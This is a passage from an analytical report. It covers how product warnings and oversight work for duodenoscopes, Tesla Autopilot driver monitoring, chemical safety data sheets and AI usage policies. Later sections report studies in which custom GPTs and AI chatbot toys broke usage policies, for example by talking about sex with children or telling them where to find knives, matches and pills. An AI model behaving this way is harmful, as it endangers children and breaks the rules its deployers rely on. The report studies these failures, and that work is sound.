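The later data favour the redesign, with some reservations. Fujifilm withdrew its fixed-cap model before finishing the study of it, so the table compares Fujifilm's new instrument with its competitors' old ones. The makers had used the human factors results to write new instructions for the new models, and users had a high success rate when those instructions were tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the cap and how much from the manual. With 57% of the sampling done, 2 of 417 samples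 (0.5%) from Fujifilm's new model had been positive, a lower rate than in the final results. If the study reached its planned size, nearly 2% of the remaining samples must have been positive.

Not every design change works so well. Olympus had modified the TJF-Q180V to reduce the risk of infection, and the FDA cleared the modified version in January 2016, but the model still had a contamination rate of 4.1%. Disposable caps also give staff the new task of attaching them correctly. By April 2020 the makers had reported ten malfunctions, such as caps falling off during a procedure, though the FDA knew of no injuries. A fully disposable duodenoscope needs no cleaning between patients.

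By April 2022 no maker sold fixed-cap duodenoscopes in the United States. The final Fujifilm figure came that June, almost nine years after the first alert, while the FDA still listed the studies of comparable Olympus and Pentax models as in progress. Hospitals still clean many endoscopes by hand, which *Novel technology for automated cleaning of flexible endoscopes* (Alfa, 2025) describes as especially prone to error. Engineers are now trying to automate the cleaning, and one recent system replaces brushes and detergent with pulses of fast-moving water and compressed air.

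### Supervising Autopilot

Makers of driver-assistance systems instruct drivers to supervise them, which is similar to what an AI developer asks of a human reviewer. Autopilot, which Tesla sold until early 2026, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Tesla tells owners the system cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

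Tesla supplemented the manual with a sensor in the steering wheel, which for years checked for the small turning force of a driver's hands. If it detected none, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder and brighter alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In effect, Tesla assumed that a driver was paying attention if the sensor detected this force.

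In 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" after a fatal crash in 2018. The board also accused the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, of "scant oversight" (Carrier Management (2022)). NHTSA opened its own investigation in 2021 and closed it in April 2024.

It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In most of the other 256, the car skidded on a slippery road or the driver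 had turned off the automatic steering without realising it.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long drivers had to react in 109 frontal crashes with good enough data. The hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the agency could tell what the driver did, the driver braked less than a second before impact or did not brake at all. These drivers had nonetheless met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

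Because NHTSA began with crashes, its data cannot show what share of Autopilot drivers pay attention. Tesla could not readily supply a reliable crash rate, although its cars send it data. The company mostly received reports of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla's system had never reported to the company.

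The agency put much of the blame on the design. Autopilot did a great deal with few checks on the driver, which made Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems. The car resisted a driver's attempts to steer and turned off the automatic steering if the driver persisted, which may have discouraged people from taking part in the driving. Competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, is consistent with this view. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and different kinds of people may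 buy each type of car.

### A month behind the wheel

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also filmed volunteers as they got used to such systems. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video.)

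The pattern was less uniform among 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which IIHS had recruited from frequent highway drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. A short trial in the first week would have underestimated distraction in the first two groups but measured it fairly accurately in the third.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver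 accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to answer a reminder quickly, usually by nudging the wheel. Around the time of the alerts, they also looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more often and did more things unrelated to driving. A company that tracked only escalations would have concluded that its drivers were improving.

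Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common this is among Tesla's customers, and the researchers could not say how much it raised the risk of a crash. But with a month of driving per person, the study found that people could satisfy Tesla's check without paying attention. NHTSA took years to reach the same finding from wreckage and data logs. Tesla could have run such a trial before it sold the system, and the Volvo studies suggest that the trial should have lasted several weeks.

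### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million US cars that had Autopilot, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes in the software update that Tesla issued as the remedy. The update made the warning text larger on two models and moved it higher on the screen. It increased monitoring just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway. It also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system had repeatedly forced out of Autopilot, and a new setting meant to keep drivers from switching off the automatic steering without noticing. What the car would do, and where, stayed largely the same.

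By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few manuals or warning letters reach as large a share of their intended readers.

It is unclear whether the update made drivers more attentive. On the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened a second one into the remedy. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars, but that count proves little alone, since two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software. The agency was still asking Tesla for the mileage it needed to calculate a rate. Its laboratory test was more worrying, because with the camera inside the car covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The new steering setting was also off by default in recalled cars, and a driver who had turned it on could turn it off again,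 even while driving.

A dispute about advertising led to the larger change to the product. In December 2025 a California judge ruled on allegations that Tesla had exaggerated what its cars could do, and the state was ready to suspend the company's sales licence for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the Autopilot name in California and clarifying when its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, needs supervision (Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026)). It also removed automatic steering from new cars, effectively ending Autopilot as a product, according to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*.

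Full Self-Driving still depends on an attentive driver. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation into how the system behaves when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its cameras' view. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before impact, or not at all. Even a driver who responds to every warning can do little about one that comes so late.

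### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first federal jury verdict over such a crash (Insurance Journal (2026)). The driver, McGee, had settled separately. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

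The jury put most of the blame on the driver, but it did not accept that his duty to watch the road relieved Tesla of its own duty. The case also involved what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A company that publishes such a message has less excuse for being surprised when drivers stop supervising.

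Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict, objecting to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general also sided with the company. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can refile it next session, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

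## Do safety data sheets change how chemicals are handled?

The maker of an industrial solvent is less able to predict how customers will use its product than an endoscope maker, which sells to hospitals, or a carmaker, which sells to drivers. One drum may end up in a paint factory and the next in a print shop or a university laboratory, after passing through several traders. The maker writes a safety data sheet to tell all these users how to stay safe. The sheet serves much the same purpose as the model card and developer guide for an AI model.

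A safety data sheet can protect workers only if it is accurate and someone at the workplace understands and acts on it. European law also gives customers a way to tell suppliers how they use a chemical.

### The sheet and the label

The standard sheet has 16 sections, including ones on composition, hazards, first aid, storage and protective equipment. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required manufacturers and importers of hazardous chemicals to write these sheets since 1985. Employers must make them available to employees, medical staff and local fire departments, as LSU's *Material Safety Data Sheets* explains. In the European Union, suppliers must give the sheet to their business customers, who must apply its safety measures.

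A label carries much less information than a safety data sheet. Under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme, it has a pictogram such as a flame or a skull and crossbones, a signal word ("Danger" or "Warning") and some standard hazard statements. A label might warn that a liquid damages skin, while the sheet should add which glove material keeps the liquid out and for how long. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) reports that workers can consult both documents but consumers generally see only the label.

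### How accurate are the sheets?

The problem often starts with suppliers, who give customers incomplete safety data sheets. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 studies that used methods ranging from laboratory analysis to site audits. Most of the studies presented evidence that sheets left out some of the chemicals in a product, including known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies.

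Sheets for newer materials can be worse. Engineered nanomaterials consist of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across and tend to be more hazardous than the same substance in bulk. Hodson, Eastlake and Herbers (2019), in *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets*, scored 11 sections of one recent sheet from each of 67 manufacturers. They rated 24 sheets (36%) unreliable and 19 excellent. The other 24 were reliable with restrictions, typically because they offered generic advice such as "use adequate ventilation". Only ten sheets gave the particle size, although the manufacturers of another 16 products had published it in a separate technical document.

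The section on toxicity scored lowest. US rules do not oblige a manufacturer to test its chemicals, so it can comply while knowing little about them. Buitrago, Novello and colleagues (2021) point out in *NanoSafe III* that suppliers also often reuse data from the bulk material for nanomaterials. In South Korea, *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* (Kim and Yu, 2016) collected 125 sheets from workplaces that handled nanomaterials, and only four contained the word "nanomaterial".

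Errors are also common in sheets for ordinary chemicals. In 2011 and 2012, national inspectors coordinated by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) visited 1,181 companies, most of them makers of mixtures such as paints and detergents. Counts in ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) show that 580 of 1,112 companies (52%) had deficient sheets, though the report presents 52% as the share of sheets that were defective. Of the five sections that inspectors assessed, the one on protective equipment was deficient most often, in 18% of 3,760 sheets.

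In a later project, inspectors in 28 countries checked more than 2,500 sheets and found 35% non-compliant (Textination's *ECHA: Compliance of safety data sheets* (2024)). ECHA described this as an improvement on earlier projects, but the 52% is a share of companies, the 35% is a share of sheets, and the rules had changed in between. Glove types and breakthrough times (how long a chemical takes to get through a glove) were often missing, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings*. A worker who checked a sheet might therefore not have learned which gloves to wear.

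### Which symbols do workers understand?

In their review, Sathar and colleagues compare studies that asked workers what hazard symbols meant. The table gives the scores for GHS symbols among South African workers who regularly handled chemicals and among 150 Malaysian industrial workers. A dash means the review does not give a score.

| Symbol | South African workers | Malaysian workers |
|---|---|---|
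| Skull and crossbones | 81% or 98% | – |
| Flammable | 61% or 93% | 99% |
| Explosive | 54% | – |
| Corrosive | among the lowest | – |
| Compressed gas | among the lowest | 27% |

The review gives two sets of South African scores without explaining the difference, which may come from how strictly the researchers marked the answers. In the lower set, more than 50% of answers were correct for only three of the twelve symbols. Workers in both countries did well on the flame and badly on the gas cylinder. A supplier could reasonably expect workers to recognise the most familiar symbols but should be wary of relying on the rest.

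Symbols that show a precaution also did poorly. A separate study tested 115 farm workers in South Africa's Western Cape on ten pesticide pictograms, and only the one for wearing gloves scored above 50%, at 75%. More than half the workers did not know that pesticide labels carried pictograms. Many had not been trained in the intended meanings, so they interpreted the drawings based on their own surroundings.

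Training helps, but it is hard to forecast how much. In a US experiment, participants learned what each symbol meant and were given a description of an accident involving it. Afterwards, those aged 18 to 35 answered 88% correctly and those aged 50 to 67 answered 68% correctly. In a similar study by the same researcher five years later, the younger group scored 43% and the older group 41%. It is also unclear who will struggle. Better-educated workers understood more symbols in Malaysia, but a Zambian survey found no effect of education.

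These tests are also weak evidence of how people behave. Someone who identifies a skull and crossbones knows the contents are poisonous, but may not know that the vapour is the main danger or that the fan above the bench is too weak.

### From the sheet to the workbench

Safety data sheets can change how chemicals are handled only if workers or their managers consult them. In their review, Nicol and colleagues found that awareness and use of the sheets were poor in the workplaces studied, and that workers understood less when the layout was bad and the language complex. The reviewed studies spanned more than 15 years, so the problem was long-standing. Ho (2024) likewise notes that many sheets contain dense, technical text, which is especially hard for workers with lower literacy.

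In the European inspections of 2011 and 2012, 97% of companies had the required sheets on site. Workers formally had access to the relevant information at 93% of the companies where inspectors checked this, but the figure was 79% when inspectors looked more closely at what happened in practice, a difference that an audit of paperwork would have missed.

Inspectors also checked whether 664 companies had put the recommended safety measures in place, and confirmed that 69% had. For about another fifth, the law did not yet require the detailed safety instructions in question. At the remaining companies, roughly one in ten, the instructions were required but inspectors did not confirm the measures. This is a much better record than that of US doctors after the diabetes warning on antipsychotics.

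The sheets may not have caused the good practice. European employers already had to protect workers from chemicals under older workplace-safety laws, so a company may have installed its extractor fan years before anyone read the sheet. The inspectors saw each workplace once and had no before-and-after figures like those for the diabetes warning, so they could count the companies that had the measures but couldn't tell how many had them because of the sheet.

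### How European law connects suppliers and users

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, calls a company that uses chemicals in its work a "downstream user". The law is meant to match the supplier's advice to what these users do. The central document is the exposure scenario, which describes the conditions for using a substance safely, such as the temperature, the length of the task, the ventilation and the protective equipment. A safety data sheet with exposure scenarios attached is called an "extended" safety data sheet.

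Suppose a furniture workshop buys a solvent to thin the glue that it sprays onto chair seats (the example is invented). The system should then work as follows:

1. The manufacturer or importer assesses the solvent. If it makes or imports at least ten tonnes a year and the substance is hazardous, it must write an exposure scenario for each use it intends to support.
2. It attaches the scenarios to the data sheet, and every trader in the chain passes on the relevant ones.
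3. The workshop checks whether the scenarios cover its own use. Suppose they cover brushing but not spraying. The workshop may tell its supplier that it sprays, and the supplier must then assess spraying and describe safe conditions for it, or explain why it cannot support that use.
4. If the workshop prefers not to tell the supplier, it can assess the risks of spraying itself and report to ECHA. (Some users are exempt from this assessment.) Otherwise it has to switch to brushing, find a supplier that covers spraying, or stop using the solvent.
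5. Once a scenario covers its use, the workshop must apply the measures in it and give its workers access to the information.
6. If the workshop learns that a recommended measure is inappropriate, it must tell its supplier.

The law requires a company to report an inappropriate measure in its supplier's advice, but lets it choose whether to report a use that the advice does not cover.

### What inspectors found

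Inspectors tested this system in 2017 at 898 companies in 29 countries. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) records at least one breach at 18% of them. National authorities chose which companies to visit, so the sample may not represent European industry. Inspectors checked whether companies had written the safety advice, passed it on and applied it, but not whether the advice was good.

Of the 519 end users (companies at the end of the supply chain), 76% had received exposure scenarios. Most of the others had received an ordinary data sheet, but 92% of those asked had never enquired why the scenarios were missing. Of the companies with scenarios, 90% were using the substance within the conditions described. Multiplying 76% by 90% suggests that roughly two-thirds of end users had received supplier instructions that matched what they were doing.

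The remaining 10% were about 36 companies, and only one had written its own assessment, as the law's fourth step provides. Some of the others may have been exempt, but a supplier that counted on customers to assess unsupported uses would have been badly mistaken.

Inspectors also asked companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as distributors and makers of mixtures, whether they had passed information back to their suppliers. Their answers varied greatly depending on the kind of information.

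| What the company had noticed | Its position in law | Told the supplier | Companies asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommended measure was inappropriate or unnecessary | Duty | 98% | 45 |
| The sheet lacked information that the company had | Duty | 91% | 35 |
| The sheet did not cover one of its uses | Right | 30% | 110 |

The obvious explanation is that companies do what the law requires, though their answers may also have been affected by talking to an inspector, who could hold their silence against them only in the first two cases. They may also have had commercial reasons for keeping quiet in the third, because telling a supplier about a new use can give away a product idea or lead the supplier to refuse to support it. Challenging an unnecessary measure, by contrast, may save money. Fear of punishment is probably not the main reason, since inspectors mostly gave advice and imposed only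 28 fines in the whole project.

Suppliers often made little use of what they could have learned. Of the 456 asked, 77% sent every customer the same set of exposure scenarios. Nearly a third of suppliers attached between 11 and 50 scenarios to a sheet, and about a third of sheets with several scenarios had no table of contents.

The scenarios were often poor. ECHA staff examined 82 of them, along with the assessments behind them, and found faulty exposure estimates and vague safety measures. Inspectors complained of phrases too general to act on and conditions a user could not check. For example, some scenarios called for an extractor that reduces exposure by a given percentage, which a workshop owner cannot easily measure. A company can comply with such a scenario on paper without anyone knowing whether its workers are safe.

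### The case for short guides

Pipke and Wilmes (2022), of Germany's workplace-safety institute BAuA, argue in *Risikokommunikation zum Schutz vor Gefahrstoffen am Arbeitsplatz* that the longer sheets serve small firms badly. They accept that REACH has improved the data in the sheets, but the sheets have also become much longer, and some of their contents are superfluous or poorly suited to assessing the risks of a particular job. Large companies have safety specialists who can pick out what matters. But 96% of companies in Germany have fewer than 50 employees, and there the person responsible for chemicals may be an owner who also works on the shop floor.

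Since 2005 BAuA has offered such firms a simpler scheme, the EMKG. The user combines a few facts about the chemical from the data sheet with some about the task, and the scheme gives a control level for skin contact, for inhalation, and for fire and explosion. Each level leads to short practical guides, some with videos that show, for instance, how a badly placed extractor increases a worker's exposure. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, also recommends giving small firms shorter advice with icons and less jargon, in addition to the full sheet.

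The diagnosis is plausible, but there is little evidence that the guides work. Pipke and Wilmes do not report whether firms with the guides handle chemicals more safely than firms with only the sheets. They report that people ordered or downloaded the guides, posters and cardboard dials about 5,000 times a year each, and concede that a BAuA project found the scheme was only partly reaching small firms. The guides also take their inputs from the sheet, so an error in the sheet's hazard classification would produce the wrong control level.

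Data from the 2011 and 2012 inspections cast some doubt on the diagnosis. ECHA reported in 2013 that 48% of small and medium-sized companies had put the recommended measures in place, compared with 57% of larger ones. But the counts given beside those percentages are 379 of 551 and 78 of 113, which are both 69%. If the counts are right, size made no difference. Most of these companies made chemical products, though, and a small paint maker probably knows more about solvents than a small joinery does. The smallest companies were also the most likely to have broken a chemicals rule of some kind, at 73%, compared with 55% of medium-sized ones.

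### Does reporting uses make practice more predictable?

In principle, a supplier that hears from its customers should be better at predicting what they will do. If it learns that some of them spray a product meant for brushing, it can write advice for spraying and perhaps decline to support the riskiest uses. An AI developer that knew only its customers' names would have no such opportunity.

In the 2017 inspections, 43% of 258 companies in the middle of the supply chain had a use that their supplier's safety data sheet did not cover, and 70% of those had not told the supplier. About three in ten of the companies therefore had an uncovered use that they had not reported. A supplier could not assume that its list of uses was complete just because customers had not reported any others.

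Even a complete list of uses would not show whether workers follow the precautions. Knowing that a workshop sprays glue helps the supplier choose the right precautions, but the supplier would need visits, measurements or some other check at the workplace to find out whether the extractor is on or whether anyone has replaced the mask filters. The strongest case for the two-way system is that it corrects bad instructions. 98% of companies said they had told their supplier about unsuitable measures, and most then received a reply. This makes the advice more realistic and may make people more likely to follow it, but the inspections did not compare companies that had reported their uses with companies that had not.

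The EU has gone beyond exchanging information for diisocyanates, ingredients of polyurethane foam that can cause severe asthma and skin allergies. About five million EU workers come into contact with them, and the number of illnesses, some 6,500 cases a year, has barely fallen since 2005 despite the existing rules. According to Pipke and Wilmes, a restriction adopted in 2020 allows producers to sell diisocyanates only to companies that show they have trained their workers for the specific task. The producers' associations supply the training material in 24 languages.

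This resembles the certification of doctors who prescribe fast-acting fentanyl and may have the same weakness, because a producer will know that a customer's workers have had the training but not whether they apply it. BAuA has planned a long-term study of diisocyanate workers' health to find out whether the restriction works. In 2027, inspectors across the EU will check whether employers are applying the measures recommended in data sheets, including those for diisocyanates, and a report is planned for 2028 (Warmington (2025), in *REF-15 will focus on enforcement*).

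## Do businesses follow AI developers' usage policies?

Researchers can rarely go inside a business to check whether it follows an AI developer's usage policy, unlike the European inspectors who could enter a workshop and see whether it had an extractor. So they have tested products that anyone can open or buy, chiefly talking toys and the custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. They found many breaches in both, but these results are a poor guide to whether hospitals or insurers comply.

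### Two measurements of the GPT Store

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose by writing instructions for it, uploading documents or connecting it to outside services. The builder cannot change the underlying model. Anyone can build one, and companies such as IKEA and Canva have done so. Builders can publish a custom GPT in the GPT Store once it passes OpenAI's review, which uses a mix of automated and human checks.

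Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid academic dishonesty, compromising other people's privacy, and chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship. They found the chatbots by searching OpenAI's store for words such as "homework", "hacking" and "girlfriend". Their software sent each chatbot five direct requests and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the answers. They counted a chatbot as in breach if even one answer broke the rule.

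By this standard, 459 of the 782 chatbots (58.7%) were in breach. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to cybersecurity. A chatbot's theme was a very good predictor of whether it was in breach, unlike its popularity, which had almost no predictive value.

GPT-4o's labels matched a human annotator's on nearly all of 40 sample answers. But OpenAI's rules are so brief that the researchers had to write longer versions before anyone could apply them, so they were measuring compliance with their own reading of the policy. When three of them labelled a small sample independently, they mostly agreed about answers to direct requests. For answers to indirect requests, their agreement was little better than chance, and they left those answers out of the main test. Builders may find it equally hard to tell what the rules allow.

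A much larger survey found far fewer problems. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using the 10,000 most common English words, and collected 755,297 custom GPTs. They then used a language model and human reviewers to look for chatbots that openly offered something OpenAI prohibits, judging by the name, description and suggested opening questions. They identified 2,051 as misused, or 0.27%.

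| | Test of three themes | Survey of the store |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers found the chatbots | Keywords linked to three rules | 10,000 common English words |
| Number of chatbots | 782 | 755,297 |
| What counted as a breach | At least one of five answers broke a rule | The chatbot advertised a forbidden use |
| In breach | 459 (58.7%) | 2,051 (0.27%) |

The first rate is more than 200 times the second, but both can be right because a search for "girlfriend" leads to the part of the store where breaches of the romance rule are concentrated. If the 459 chatbots had been the only ones in breach in a store of 755,297, the overall rate would have been 0.06%.

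The researchers also looked for different things. One of the most widely used academic chatbots was described only as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when Rodriguez and colleagues asked, which they counted as a breach. A survey of descriptions would have missed this.

The rules differed as well. Shen and colleagues used a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud, malware and pornography, that had no category for romantic companionship. They left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's guidelines on these had become unclear and might have produced false positives. Developers now ask deployers for human review in these areas, so the larger survey provides little evidence about the duties that matter most to a hospital or an insurer.

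Builders can also escape detection by lying in their chatbots' descriptions. When the team separately checked the web addresses attached to custom GPTs, they found 446 chatbots connected to domains that security tools flagged as malicious, mostly for phishing or malware. Some posed as legitimate services, such as new trading platforms, and had passed OpenAI's review. The 0.27% figure is therefore better understood as the share of chatbots that openly break the rules.

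### Breaches that came with the model

If a custom GPT writes a student's essay, the builder may not have caused it, because ordinary ChatGPT might have written the essay too. To check whether violations came from the builders' changes or the underlying model, Rodriguez and colleagues gave the same requests to the unmodified models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They were able to do this for 688 of the chatbots, 382 of which had broken the usage policies.

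GPT-4 also broke the rules in 348 (91%) of those 382 cases, and GPT-4o did so in the same number. The other 34 chatbots, about 5% of the 688, broke a rule when GPT-4 did not. In another 14 cases, GPT-4 broke a rule and the custom chatbot complied. Overall, GPT-4 broke the rules on 53% of the sets of requests and the custom chatbots on 56%, so customisation raised the rate by only about three percentage points.

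These inherited breaches are mainly OpenAI's failure. A builder who publishes a document-search tool would have to anticipate academic cheating, write an instruction against it, and hope the model followed it. The researchers argue that builders will struggle to follow a policy that the underlying model does not follow.

The romantic chatbots are a partial exception. OpenAI's rule forbids custom GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". ChatGPT may respond romantically when a user asks, but that is not its purpose. Someone who publishes a virtual girlfriend has chosen that purpose and broken the rule, regardless of how the unmodified model would have answered. Several of the romantic chatbots also had romantic personas or links to outside services offering similar chatbots, which the ordinary models did not produce. The share of builders who broke the rules through their own choices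 is therefore higher than 5%, but clearly lower than 58.7%.

The inherited breaches can still help a developer forecast its customers' behaviour. They indicate that builders rarely add effective restraints that the model lacks. OpenAI could have learned roughly how its custom chatbots would behave by testing its own model before the store opened.

### A teddy bear with an adult's chatbot

Toys are a better test of what businesses do, since a company has to design, market and sell them. The children who use them also can't be expected to notice a problem. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI has said it is up to toymakers to "keep minors safe" and protect them from unsuitable content.

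The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first included AI chatbot toys in its toy tests in November 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that some could have disturbing conversations. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, received the worst publicity. It talked at length about sexual topics and told researchers where to find knives, matches and pills.

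OpenAI told PIRG that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to the technology news site Futurism. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit, but resumed sales before the end of the month. Futurism then found that the web portal where customers chose a model for Kumma offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month.

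On December 16, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote about the issue to six toymakers, including FoloToy and Mattel, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026). The National (2025) reported that Mattel, which has a partnership with OpenAI, had postponed its plans for AI toys after protests.

In January, Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, published its own tests of three AI toys. All three had guardrails around sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were not appropriate for children. The toymakers had added the kind of safeguard a developer would expect, but it did not work well enough. A survey asking whether they filtered content would still have recorded full compliance.

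PIRG next looked at how a toymaker gets access to a model. In March 2026, it reported on signing up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the five platforms to build chatbots that simulated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

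All this happened even though the companies restrict children's use of their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13, and Anthropic's is 18. Google told developers not to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that sellers claimed used its Gemini models. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

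OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer using its service, that it acts against those it finds breaking them, and that it runs classifiers (programs that automatically flag certain content) to help protect minors. It also said that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. That claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name or been running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. The sellers' claims about Gemini could be wrong for similar reasons.

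The sign-up test also has limits. PIRG looked like a small new customer with a credit card, and a large toymaker negotiating a contract might face more questions. A 15-minute demonstration also doesn't show whether a company would notice a real toy once thousands of children were talking to it. Asking about the product is a fairly weak check, because a customer can give a false answer, much as doctors in the fentanyl programme could sign a form without following the rule. But asking would at least let a company count the customers who answer truthfully.

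### The 2026 toy tests

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and explained where in the house to look for knives and other hazards, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toymaker that tested its product with a few short exchanges could have believed it was safe.

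Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, had also failed in 2025. Alilo said that December that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough. FoloToy's Kumma did much better than the year before, and cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Both companies had received bad publicity and promised a review, but only Kumma passed the next test. FoloToy had also lost its access to OpenAI's models, at least officially, which may have given it a stronger reason to improve, though two toys are too few to tell.

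It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the toymakers, because PIRG did not separate the toys' faults from those of the underlying models. Rodriguez's team had done so for custom GPTs. Cross told Daily Voice that the models in these toys were designed for adults and that AI companies were leaving it to "unvetted third parties" to make them safe. If Cross is right, the toymaker's safeguard has to supply nearly all the protection a child gets. The failures at Alilo and GoLabs would then be evidence of how hard it is to make these models safe for children, as well as of how carefully the companies tried.

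On November 23, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT. These listings are fairly direct evidence that some sellers knew about age limits and met them only by entering a higher age in the listing.

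Amazon initially replied that sellers must comply with the law and that it supported efforts to develop guardrails. eBay said it continually reviewed its policies. Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) reported that by December 2 Amazon was removing most AI toys for children from its site. Brands now need advance approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Walmart and Macy's had taken similar steps about two weeks earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026).

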